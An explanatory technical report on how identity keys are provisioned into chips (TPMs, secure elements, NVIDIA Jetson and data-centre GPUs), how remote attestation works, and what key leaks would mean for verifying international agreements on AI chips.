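# Identity Keys Installed in Chips at Manufacture, and What Happens When They Leak

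## What an identity key on a chip proves

Many chips leave the factory holding a secret number that no other chip should have. The chip uses this number, called its identity key, to answer remote queries in a way that shows who made it and which unit it is. SIM cards, bank cards, electronic identity cards, phones, PCs and the processors that train AI models all carry such keys. Phone networks, banks, governments and cloud customers act on the answers. Engineers use the term "provisioning" for the factory steps that give a chip its key.

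An identity key identifies a chip only while the key stays secret. People have copied keys out of chips, which lets them impersonate those chips. People have also stolen the keys that manufacturers use to vouch for their products, which lets them create identities for chips that never existed.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

An identity key is usually one half of a pair. The secret half stays in the chip and produces signatures. The public half, which anyone may know, checks them. (SIM cards work differently: the card and the phone network hold the same secret, so a thief can take it from either.)

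RSA, one of the older signature schemes, is simple enough to work by hand with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair n = 33 and e = 3, and the secret key is d = 7. To sign the number 4, the chip computes 4<sup>7</sup> and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check that signature with the public key alone by dividing 16<sup>3</sup> by 33, which leaves 4, the number the chip signed. A forger would have to work out d, and the known way to do that is to split n into its prime factors. This is easy for 33, but nobody is known to be able to do it for a well-chosen n of about 600 digits. Real systems first shorten the message to a fixed-length digest and sign the digest.

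A public key is just a number, so a verifier can't tell from the key alone whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the format that internet software uses. Each certificate contains a serial number, the names of the issuer and the holder, the holder's public key and the dates between which the certificate is valid, all signed by the issuer. None of this needs to be secret, and any alteration makes the signature invalid, so a chip can send its certificate through untrusted machines.

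The verifier still needs the issuer's public key to check the issuer's signature, and it starts out trusting only a few public keys. A chain of certificates links the issuer's key to one of those trusted keys. Typically, a chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an issuing key, and the issuing key signs the certificates of individual chips. The root key has no key above it, so it signs its own certificate, and the verifier trusts it only because it arrived by some reliable route, for example built into the verifier's software.

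A key can leak long before its certificate expires. The issuer can then revoke the certificate by announcing that nobody should accept it any more. Issuers traditionally do this with a revocation list, a dated and signed list of the revoked certificates' serial numbers, published every hour, day or week. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the issuer learns of a theft just after publishing one list, verifiers may not hear of it until the next. An online lookup service shortens the wait, but verifiers have to trust the service. Neither method helps with a theft that nobody has noticed.

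### A challenge and a response

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for these exchanges in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the device that has to provide evidence about itself, and the verifier is the party that examines that evidence. A relying party, such as a bank's server deciding whether to deal with a particular machine, acts on the verifier's conclusion. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device, typically with a certificate. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

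In its simplest form the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its identity key. In some designs a second key does the signing and the identity key vouches for that one.
3. The chip sends back the signature, its own certificate and any certificates between its own and the root.
4. The verifier confirms that the signed number is the one it sent, and checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate.
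5. The verifier works down the chain from the root key. For each certificate it checks the signature, the validity dates, the revocation list and whether the issuer's name matches the holder's name one step up.

The nonce has to be unpredictable because the chip's past responses are not secret. If the verifier sent the same nonce every time, anyone who had recorded one correct response could resend it without having the key.

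Many chips also support attestation, in which they sign the nonce together with a report on the software they are running. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a device can build this report in layers. Code in read-only memory computes a digest of the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and so on. The verifier compares these digests with reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer. Nothing on the device measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

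A verifier can also keep a database of the public keys it accepts instead of using certificates. It then trusts particular devices rather than everything the manufacturer might vouch for. However, somebody has to enter every device, and Birkholz and colleagues note that using an endorser scales better when there are many. A public-key register is a list of this kind that is fixed at manufacture and covers every genuine chip. A verifier that checks the register will reject new public keys that a thief certifies with a stolen issuing key, because they are not on the list.

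### What a correct answer leaves open

If every check passes, the verifier knows that something able to use this identity key signed the number after the verifier chose it. This result is easy to overinterpret.

A correct answer to a challenge doesn't show how many copies of the key exist. A clone, which is a second device using a copied identity key, produces signatures exactly as valid as the original's. Further challenges can't distinguish the two devices, because they test only for possession of the key, and both devices have it. A verifier might happen to notice both answering at the same time from different places, but that evidence comes from outside the cryptography.

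A correct answer also does not show that the object in front of the inspector produced it. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) describes a confidential meeting whose host wants proof that every guest's phone has its microphone off. A guest's phone can forward the host's challenge to an accomplice's phone elsewhere, whose microphone really is off, and pass the reply back. No key has leaked, and the chip in the accomplice's phone is working properly, but it cannot detect that its answer will be used for a different device. Connecting the guest's phone to the host's equipment by cable does not prevent this, because software on the phone can still relay the challenge.

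Their example depends on the host not knowing in advance which key belongs to which phone. A verifier with a register of public keys can detect an answer from another genuine chip, because it will not match the entry. But the challenge might still reach the right chip in the wrong place. The register is also only as reliable as the original matching of keys to physical objects, which someone had to do, presumably during provisioning.

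According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), attestation does not establish where the attested code runs, and users normally assume the location. The usual remedy is to time the device's reply to a server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a quick reply places the device near the server, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because the owner may have added a delay.

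Timing the reply to a challenge locates the device that answered, which may not be the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as the main security problem with having AI chips report their own location, because anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another device pose as the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe a decoy that stays behind and answers the challenges while the owner moves the real chip.

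One proposal is to identify the chip by small manufacturing differences instead of by its key. A program makes the parts of a graphics processor all try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they arrive differs from one chip to the next. On 24 of NVIDIA's H200 processors, rented from a cloud service, a single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs always did. This is promising, but 24 chips is a small sample, and the method has not been tested against heat, transport, ageing or an opponent trying to imitate a chip. It also makes it harder to check a chip's location by how quickly it responds. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who found a way to run the program one per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres.

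Finally, the verifier learns little from the answer about what the chip is doing. The nonce shows when the chip signed, but an attestation report can contain much older information, such as digests taken when the machine started up. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can also change immediately after it produces the report. More frequent challenges shorten the time such a change can go unnoticed, but don't eliminate it. A report that lists approved software also does not by itself reveal the job, because the same driver can be used to run a weather model or train a language model.

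### Four kinds of key

How much damage a theft does depends mostly on which key the thief has.

With one device's identity key, he can answer as that device. The issuer can repair this by revoking a single certificate, once somebody notices.

Some manufacturers install the same key in many devices, often for privacy, so that a verifier learns only that a device belongs to a large group. Such a key is called a batch key when it is used for attestation. Anyone who extracts it from one device can impersonate any device in the group. Verifiers cannot tell which device leaked the key, and revoking it shuts out all the legitimate devices along with the thief.

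Someone who steals an issuing key can create any number of certificates for devices that the manufacturer never made. Cooper and colleagues warn that such a theft "may have a catastrophic effect", partly because the thief may also be able to sign false revocation lists. The authority above the issuer must then revoke the stolen key's certificate, after which every device certificate signed with that key stops verifying, including genuine ones. A root key has no authority above it, so each verifier has to remove it from its own list of trusted keys, and a verifier that nobody updates will go on accepting it. An issuer that loses its key and has no backup can no longer sign revocation lists, even if nobody stole the key.

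A chip runs only low-level software signed with the vendor's firmware-signing key, so anyone who holds that key can write software that the chip accepts as the vendor's own. In many designs this software measures everything loaded after it or has access to the identity key, so the holder may be able to make a genuine chip with a valid certificate sign a false report about itself, without forging an identity. Revoking certificates does not fix the cause. The vendor has to make chips reject the old signing key, which may be impossible if the factory recorded it in fuses, a kind of memory that can be written only once.

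### Why states might want chip identities

Several proposals would limit advanced AI by limiting chips, which requires an inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and found a registry of chip locations in seven and tracking of chip production in six. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each country to register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen NVIDIA H100 processors, listing the type, number and location of the chips and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy them only under supervision. Inspectors could check much of this by eye, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections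 could start immediately, given access to the data centres. But a well-protected identity key is hard to copy, whereas a printed serial number is easy to copy onto another board. If each key exists in only one chip, inspectors could challenge every chip in a hall without counting any of them twice. They could also challenge a shipment on departure and arrival to confirm that the same chips arrived, and challenge a chip just before its destruction to make sure they remove the right entry from the register. The keys don't help in transit, because the chips have no power. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), location checks by timing start working only once the chips are installed in a data centre and connected to a network.

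## How factories put identity keys into chips: TPMs and secure elements

The best documented example of provisioning is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs and servers. A TPM stores keys and signs reports on the software the machine has started. Its identity key is called the endorsement key (EK). An industry body, the Trusted Computing Group, publishes the TPM standards, so the order of events in the factory is fairly easy to follow. Manufacturers keep most details of their own processes private.

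### From seed to certificate

A TPM's identity starts with a large random number, the endorsement seed. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), either the chip generates this seed or the TPM manufacturer generates it and writes it in. Every TPM must have a different seed, with at least twice as many bits as the security strength of any algorithm on the chip. For example, a TPM whose strongest algorithm offers 128 bits of security needs a seed of at least 256 bits. If a TPM is switched on without a seed, it makes one automatically, according to the group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which sets the security requirements laboratories use to evaluate these chips.

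The TPM then derives the EK from the seed and a template, which specifies the type of key. The same seed and template always produce the same EK, so the chip does not have to store the key and can recreate it when needed. One seed can produce several EKs for different algorithms. The TPM never releases the seed, but the standard templates are public, so anyone who kept a copy of the seed from the factory could calculate the chip's EKs on an ordinary computer.

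Next, factory equipment reads the public half of the EK and sends it to the manufacturer's certificate authority. The authority normally keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that signs on request without revealing the key. The HSM signs a certificate for the EK, and the factory writes it into the TPM's permanent memory. Software on the finished PC can later read the certificate, have the TPM recreate the EK and confirm that its public key matches the one in the certificate.

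An HSM makes the issuing key hard to copy, but it doesn't verify that certificate requests are legitimate. Someone who controls the factory computer that submits the requests can send in their own public key and receive a genuine certificate for it, without stealing any key. The profile forbids an issuer to certify an EK unless it is satisfied that the key came from a conforming TPM or was put into one through an evaluated process, but doesn't specify how the issuer should check this.

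### The contents of the certificate

The Trusted Computing Group lists version 2.7 of the EK profile as current since March 2026. The public draft of version 2.6, from July 2024, requires the certificate to name the TPM's manufacturer, model and original firmware version, identify the issuer's key and state what the EK may do. The certificate must also state that the EK's holder is not a certificate authority, so that a TPM cannot use its EK to certify other keys. A factory that stores the certificate chain on the chip must leave out the root certificate.

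Earlier versions of the profile allowed the certificate to state whether the EK came from inside the chip or from outside. The draft advises manufacturers to leave this out, which matters to anyone worried about leaks. Software on the machine can read a TPM setting that records the origin of the seed, but a remote verifier who has only the certificate cannot tell whether the manufacturer could have kept a copy.

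The draft suggests that a PC's EK certificate might last 5 to 10 years. For servers, routers and similar equipment, it recommends an expiry date at the end of the year 9999, so a key stolen from one of these machines effectively never expires. The addresses where a verifier could look up revocations are optional. The draft also leaves open how a manufacturer should recover from the theft of an issuing key.

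These keys will eventually need replacing even if nobody steals them, because a large quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key. In *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group announced a TPM specification that adds EKs based on ML-KEM, an algorithm designed to resist such attacks.

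### How a remote party checks the EK

A PC's TPM usually creates a separate attestation key to sign challenges, rather than signing them with the EK. The EK is unique and lasts for years, so signing with it would make the machine easy to track, and the profile recommends that EKs in personal devices only decrypt. An exchange called credential activation then confirms that the attestation key is in the same chip as the EK. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes the usual steps.

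1. The PC sends a certificate authority the EK certificate and the public half of the attestation key.
2. The authority checks the certificate, picks a random challenge and encrypts it with the public half of the EK, together with a digest that identifies the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the challenge, but releases it only if that attestation key is loaded in the same chip. The PC sends the result back.
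4. If the result is correct, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The small RSA key from the previous section (n = 33, e = 3, d = 7) can illustrate the encryption. To send the challenge 5, the authority calculates 5<sup>3</sup> and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 26. The TPM recovers the 5 by calculating 26<sup>7</sup> and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which the PC can't do without the secret 7.

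Only the TPM enforces the condition in step 3. A thief with a copied EK can decrypt the challenge in software and ignore the condition, so he can obtain certificates for any number of attestation keys held outside a TPM. Revoking one of those certificates would not stop him, because he could use the EK to get another.

The 2025 guidance adds a version of the exchange in which the authority also learns which firmware the TPM is running and can refuse firmware with known flaws. This helps because the logic inside the TPM can fail too. In *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group disclosed a flaw in its reference code that could let an attacker obtain credentials for falsified TPM keys, and published fixes.

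Neither version establishes which machine contains the TPM. A PC maker can do this by issuing a platform certificate, a signed statement that a particular machine contains a particular TPM. The certificate is accurate only if the PC maker matched the two correctly during assembly.

### Three ways to create the secret

The quickest method for the factory is injection, in which a server generates the secret and equipment on the production line writes it into the chip. Writing a few hundred bits takes a fraction of a second, and the manufacturer can prepare the certificates in advance. But the secret also exists on the server, on the link to the production line, in the test equipment and possibly in the server's backups. The manufacturer has to trust everyone who administers these systems. It can promise to delete its copies, but outsiders have no practical way to confirm that it has deleted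 them all.

If the chip generates its own secret, no copy ever needs to exist outside it. The factory then depends on the chip's design, especially its random number generator. A bad generator can produce keys that an attacker can guess, and a dishonest designer could build one whose output only the designer can predict. Testing a few chips might not reveal either problem.

Generation on the chip can also be slow. An elliptic-curve key needs little more than a random number and one calculation, but an RSA key needs two large primes, which the chip has to search for. For a 2048-bit RSA key, each prime has 1024 bits, and only about one in 355 odd numbers of that size is prime. The chip goes through about 700 candidates on average to find both primes, though it can reject most of them quickly by dividing by small primes. The time varies from chip to chip, which is awkward on a production line.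 If the search took ten seconds on average, a million chips would occupy a single test socket for almost four months. Manufacturers have reason to speed up the search, and a shortcut by Infineon, a German chip maker, produced the weak keys in Estonia's identity cards.

A third method uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the secret from accidental differences in the silicon. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and because of small manufacturing differences, most cells usually settle at the same value each time. The pattern differs between chips, and the chip can turn it into a key each time it starts, so it doesn't have to keep the key in memory while the power is off.

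Some cells change value from one start to the next, so the chip needs error correction. Suppose five cells read 01101 in the factory, and the chip has to store the key bit 1. It writes the bit five times, 11111, and compares this with the cells, recording a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. This gives 10010, which the chip can keep in unprotected memory. If the cells later read 01001, with one error, comparing them with the stored pattern in the same way gives 11011, and the majority vote is still 1. Real designs use stronger codes and more cells, because this simple scheme fails too often. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of error, the vote fails for just under 1 per cent of key bits, and a 128-bit key would contain at least one wrong bit about two times in three.

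The name "physically unclonable" overstates the protection, because it refers only to the difficulty of making a second chip with the same differences. If the factory can read the raw pattern while it sets up the chip, it can calculate the key and keep a copy. The manufacturer has to trust the design to keep the pattern inside the chip, or trust the factory to disable test access afterwards. Some products use a PUF to encrypt a key that came from outside the chip, and a copy of that key may still exist outside. Set-up also adds test time, because the factory has to check that the cells are stable, ideally at several temperatures and voltages.

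Whether a chip's key comes from a PUF or an ordinary random number generator, the factory still has to read out the public key and get a certificate for it. Keeping the private key inside the chip prevents copying, but it doesn't stop an attacker from submitting a false public key for certification.

### A signing key for each batch

*Method for securely creating an endorsement certificate utilizing signing key pairs* (Catherman, Challener and Hoff, 2010), a patent that IBM filed in 2003, proposes a way to deal with false certificate requests. In its scenario, a PC maker keeps its certificate server at a secure site, while a plant elsewhere, often run by a contractor, builds the machines. The server receives public keys over a network and can't tell whether they came from TPMs. Putting a server in every plant would be expensive, and the plants' weaker security would put the issuing keys at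 risk.

Under the patent, the TPM vendor creates a temporary signing key for each batch of, say, 1,000 chips. It sends a certificate for this key to the PC maker's server in advance and injects the key into every chip in the batch. Each TPM uses the key once to sign the public half of its EK and then destroys its copy. The server checks the signature against the batch certificate before issuing the EK certificate. It also records failures so the PC maker can see which vendor they come from.

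Destroying the key prevents anyone from extracting it from a finished PC's TPM and using it to certify false EKs. However, the vendor created the signing key outside the chips, and anyone who copied it there could sign an EK made on a laptop, which the server would accept. The server could limit the damage by accepting no more than 1,000 requests for that batch, or by letting the batch certificate expire, as one version of the patent provides. Smaller batches would also help, but they would require more frequent injections.

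In one variant, the vendor injects the EK along with the signing key. The signature then shows that the EK passed through a genuine TPM, but it doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. The scheme still reduces the number of people who must be trusted, from everyone who can reach the plant's network to those who handle one temporary key.

### TPMs that arrive without certificates

Early practice fell well short of this. Segall's *TPM Provisioning*, a set of course slides from about 2012, reported that many manufacturers shipped TPMs with no EK, and that most of those who included one left out the certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification*, written for the older generation of TPMs, also says that factories often do not issue these certificates, though people often assume they do.

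The owner then had to create and certify the EK, as the factory would otherwise have done. Segall recommended starting each machine from a disc with a minimal operating system and no network drivers, creating the EK, and carrying its public half to the company's own certificate authority on another disc. Segall also recommended writing down a short fingerprint of the key to make sure that the authority certified the right one. These steps were meant to prevent malicious software from posing as the TPM during set-up. Segall thought this unlikely but catastrophic, since every later check would rely on the false key. The procedure required a technician to visit every machine. A script sent over the network was much cheaper, but Segall rated it as deserving extremely low trust.

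Current standards still allow this. Under the 2025 protection profile, a TPM can reach the PC maker with no key, with only an EK, or with an EK and its certificate. The laboratory's evaluation covers the TPM's development and manufacture up to that delivery, so it provides little evidence of how well a PC maker creates and certifies an EK afterwards.

Some device makers rely on lists of keys. Microsoft's *Device provisioning*, a guide for companies that connect devices to its cloud, suggests asking the TPM manufacturer for a list of the public EKs in each shipment. Otherwise, the device maker can read each key when it installs the TPM or, at the latest, the software. If another company installs the software, Microsoft advises reading the keys before then, presumably because that company could substitute its own.

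### Identities in layers

One company usually makes the TPM, another makes the computer that contains it, and someone else ends up owning the computer. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for identifying devices on networks, accommodates this by defining two kinds of identity. The device maker installs an initial identity, which should last for the device's lifetime, and the owner can add and replace local identities.

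A device's initial identity can be based on its TPM's identity. In one method the Trusted Computing Group describes, the TPM creates a new key for the device and signs a certificate request with its EK. This use of the EK is allowed in equipment such as routers, where privacy matters less. The device maker checks the EK against a list of the TPMs it has bought, then certifies the new key. The check keeps the maker from certifying a chip it didn't buy, but a thief who has copied the EK of a listed TPM could still request a certificate.

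The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), also from the Trusted Computing Group, uses another kind of layering to tie keys to the software on the chip. It is meant for devices with very little security hardware. Each chip has a unique secret that only the first code to run can read. Before starting the next program, this code combines the secret with a digest of that program, passes on the result, and blocks access to the original secret until the next restart. Each later layer can do the same. If someone changes the program, the digest changes, and so do all the keys derived from it.

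Some newer TPMs can apply this idea to the EK. The TPM's bootloader, the small program that starts its firmware, measures the firmware and derives an EK that depends on it. If the manufacturer discovers a serious flaw, it can issue new firmware, and each chip will get a new EK that the old firmware cannot calculate. This lets the chip recover from a possible leak of its identity key, which few chips can do.

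This approach has two drawbacks. First, the bootloader needs its own key to certify the new EK, so every chip now contains an issuing key, and someone who extracted it could certify false EKs in that chip's name. Second, the EK changes with every firmware update, even a harmless one. A register of EKs fixed at manufacture would be out of date after the first update, so the register would have to list the public half of a more permanent key instead, such as the bootloader's.

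### Personalisation at another company's site

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys, such as the chip in a SIM card, bank card or identity card. The factory that makes the silicon rarely knows who will use the chip. It loads an operating system and locks the chip with a transport key for shipping. Later, in a step called personalisation, a machine unlocks the chip and writes in the customer's data and keys, often at another company's site.

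For bank cards, the bank or its contractor prepares a file with the data for each card. The card's secret keys for authorising payments are typically calculated from the bank's master key and the account number, so the bank can recalculate them instead of storing millions of secrets. But anyone else with the master key can calculate them too. Many cards also have a key pair, which the contractor's server may generate and inject because this is faster than waiting for the card to generate one. HSMs at both ends encrypt the keys in transit, so the people who run the machines should not see them. The bank still has to trust the contractor's HSMs, staff and record-keeping, and a contractor that serves many banks is a good target for a thief.

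Unlike a TPM manufacturer, a card issuer cannot always avoid transferring a secret by having the chip generate it. A SIM card shares its secret with the phone network, so one copy has to be transferred.

### A device maker that does it all

Jetson modules are small NVIDIA computers for robots and other embedded devices. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are separate products with their own chain of certificates. A Jetson can run its TPM as protected software on the main processor instead of on a separate chip. No TPM vendor has provisioned this software TPM, so the company that builds the finished device must do so or hire a specialist. NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning* explains how.

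For each device, a server generates a random 256-bit secret, which the factory later burns into the processor's fuses. The server also generates a second random number, which is stored in an encrypted file on the device. When the device starts, it derives its endorsement seed in stages from the fuse secret, the serial number and the second random number. According to its documentation, NVIDIA supports only an offline method for now, in which the server requests the endorsement key (EK) certificates before the device first starts.

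The server must therefore be able to calculate each device's EK. NVIDIA advises companies to discard the fuse secret once they have the EK, its certificate and the file for burning the fuses. The remaining database contains the serial number and the second random number, which are not enough to reconstruct the EK. But a company that ignored the advice, or forgot about a backup, could reconstruct the EK of every device it had made, and nobody could tell this by examining the finished devices.

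NVIDIA also requires the certificate authority to verify that a key is in the device's TPM before signing, and suggests checking the signature on the certificate request. With the offline method, this signature is weak evidence that the key is in the TPM, because the server produces the request and a valid signature proves only that the server had the key. An online method, in which the device takes part, is due in a later release.

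The design lets two companies split the work. One runs the certificate authority and the provisioning server, which must have an HSM. The other builds the device, adds its own keys and has its factory burn the fuses, using files that the first company has encrypted and signed. This keeps the fuse secrets from the second company and its factory. However, NVIDIA notes that one company usually does both jobs, so that company controls the fuse secrets, the certificate authority and the production line.

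### Where the secrets and issuing keys are

People with access at any of the following points could copy an identity or create a false one. Not every product has all of these points. With an HSM, the main risk is that someone uses the key without permission, because the key should be very difficult to extract.

| Place | Secret or key | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's root HSM, usually kept offline | Root key | A few custodians, who can use it together |
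| Certificate authority's HSM | Issuing key for EK or device certificates | HSM operators, and anyone who controls a computer that may send it requests |
| Key-generation server, if the maker injects secrets | Seeds or identity keys, and any backups | The chip maker's administrators |
| Production line and the links to it | Secrets during injection, and raw PUF patterns if the design exposes them | Test engineers, often at a contractor |
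| TPM vendor's site, in the scheme of Catherman and colleagues | Temporary signing key for a batch | Staff who create and inject it |
| The chip | Seed, PUF secret or identity key | The chip's own firmware, and anyone who can extract the secret |
| The TPM's bootloader, if the EK depends on the firmware | Issuing key for that chip's EKs | The bootloader, and anyone who can extract the key |
| PC or device maker | Issuing key for platform certificates and initial device identities | The maker's staff, and sometimes its contract manufacturer |
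| Jetson provisioning server | Fuse secrets until deletion, second random numbers, and EKs during certification | The device maker or a specialist it hires |
| Card personalisation site | Transport keys, card keys and sometimes the card issuer's master keys | The contractor's staff, through its HSMs |
| Card issuer | Master keys, or copies of the secrets in its cards | The bank's or phone network's security staff |
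| Owner's certificate authority | Issuing key for local identities, or for EKs that arrived without certificates | The owner's IT department |

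## The identity key in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

Most companies that train large AI models use graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA, so an agreement on AI chips would mainly concern NVIDIA's products. The Hopper-generation H100 and the later Blackwell GPUs carry identity keys. NVIDIA built its attestation system for confidential computing, a feature that hides a cloud customer's code and data from the company that runs the servers. Before sending anything secret, the customer wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

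NVIDIA publishes overviews of this system but few specifications. Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together a more detailed account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They intercepted the exchanges between an H100 and its driver, the software a computer uses to control the GPU, and compared these with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

### Five certificates

The H100's chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the two that are specific to it, and the driver supplies the rest.

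| Certificate | Key it covers | Key that signs it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | The root key itself | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | An intermediate NVIDIA key, apparently for one model of GPU | Root key | Driver |
| Provisioner | The issuing key for individual GPUs | Model key | Driver |
| Device identity | The GPU's identity key | Provisioner key | GPU |
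| Attestation | The GPU's attestation key | Identity key | GPU |

The verifier may have no reason to trust the machine the driver runs on. If the driver altered the model or provisioner certificate, a signature would become invalid and the verifier would detect the change. But a root certificate signs itself, so a malicious driver could supply its own root with a complete false chain beneath it, and every signature would be valid. The verifier therefore discards the driver's root certificate and uses a copy it already has.

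As with any issuing key, a thief who had the provisioner key could certify GPUs that don't exist.

### From the fuses to the attestation key

The GPU signs attestation reports with the private half of an attestation key pair, which it derives each time it restarts. Code in read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of replaceable firmware and loads it. The GPU then derives the key pair by combining a secret from its fuses with digests of particular firmware, and signs a certificate for the public half with its identity key.

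As in the DICE scheme, a firmware update that changes the digests produces a new attestation key, so a public-key register would have to list identity keys instead. If a firmware flaw exposed an attestation key, an update would give the GPU a new one, but the thief would still have the old key and a correctly signed certificate for it. Verifiers would need a way to recognise and refuse that certificate.

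### How a verifier checks the answer

The rough sequence below combines the account by Gu and colleagues with NVIDIA's own, from the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

1. The verifier generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and obtains the GPU's certificate chain.
2. It checks the signatures up to its own copy of the root certificate, and asks NVIDIA's online revocation service about each certificate.
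3. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce, signed with its attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a digest of some piece of firmware or configuration, and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
4. The verifier uses these versions to download lists of expected digests, called reference integrity manifests, from another NVIDIA service. The manifests have their own signatures and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
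5. It compares the report with the manifests. If a digest doesn't match, the GPU fails.

A customer can run these checks on its own machine or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. Local checks can run offline, but Nertney warns that the verifier's revocation information may then be out of date.

### What NVIDIA has disclosed about provisioning

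According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and keeps the public half. The factory process destroys all copies of the private key.

If there are copies to destroy, the key probably existed outside the GPU at some point, as it would if a server generated it and the factory injected it. NVIDIA describes this method for the fuse secret in its Jetson modules, but it hasn't said whether it does the same for data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also hasn't publicly explained how the certificate authority confirms that a public key came from a real GPU, or said whether anyone outside the company has checked that no copies of the private keys survive, so buyers currently have to rely on its assurances.

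The August 2025 edition of the white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), omits the statement about destroying copies, along with the rest of the section on attesting a GPU. This may just be editing. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA promises that a Blackwell GPU never exposes its private key to software, firmware or the host computer. That would keep the key inside a finished chip, but it doesn't rule out a copy left over from the factory.

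Nobody can rewrite the fuses, so a GPU whose identity key leaks cannot get a new key. NVIDIA could revoke the GPU's certificate, but the GPU would still work and would have no trustworthy way to identify itself. A cloud customer can rent a different GPU, but an inspector who has to account for every chip would need another way to track it.

It is also unclear which of the GPU's several small control processors has access to the key. In a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, the speakers said that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but the company's patents describe a different processor, SEC2, as doing so. Gu and colleagues follow the patents in describing SEC2 as the only processor that can read the identity key. But they also found that the device identity certificate corresponds to the read-only startup code of a third processor, the GPU System Processor.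 According to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, this processor starts before SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA has moved functions between processors over time.

In their view, the difference doesn't affect security, because both SEC2 and the Foundation Security Processor are inside the part of the GPU that users must trust anyway. This is reasonable for a cloud customer. But someone estimating how hard the key would be to steal needs to know which processor can read it, because a flaw in that processor's firmware could be the easiest way to get it.

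NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that confidential computing is meant to withstand. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe its internal connections is difficult and would probably ruin the silicon. A cloud company is unlikely to destroy an expensive GPU to spy on one customer, but a state with tens of thousands of GPUs could sacrifice many of them while learning how to extract a key.

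### How much the verifier depends on NVIDIA

NVIDIA controls the root key and the issuing keys below it, so it can make any key look like the identity key of a genuine GPU. A public-key register would limit this power once the parties had fixed the list. NVIDIA should already have most of the data for the register, since it keeps the public keys, and its Device Identity Service lets a verifier look up a GPU's certificate using an identifier built into the chip. But the other parties would have to trust that NVIDIA's records were complete and contained no invented GPUs.

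Through its revocation service, NVIDIA could also make a genuine GPU fail verification by revoking its certificate, or let a stolen key stay in use by not revoking the certificate. Verifiers query the service about each certificate separately, so NVIDIA could learn which GPUs they are checking and when. Inspectors might not want a company in one of the participating countries to have that information.

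Checking a GPU's firmware means comparing its digest with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released, but not what that firmware does, because much of it is closed. NVIDIA also holds the firmware-signing key, so it could sign firmware that produced false reports and publish matching reference values, and the GPU would pass every check. A rival government would have to consider whether the US government might order NVIDIA to do this. China's regulators have already questioned the company about possible back doors.

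Legitimate repairs can also cause a GPU to fail attestation. In an advisory about attestation, NVIDIA explains that it repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. The GPUs still work, but the repair changes their measurements, and they fail attestation with some driver versions. NVIDIA says these failures are not a security vulnerability, but an inspector who saw one could not tell a repaired GPU from an altered one without NVIDIA's explanation.

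### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Blackwell changed little for a verifier checking one GPU. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical to Hopper's, with the same software and the same form of result. Customers can also use up to eight Blackwell GPUs together in confidential mode with encrypted links between them, unlike in Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

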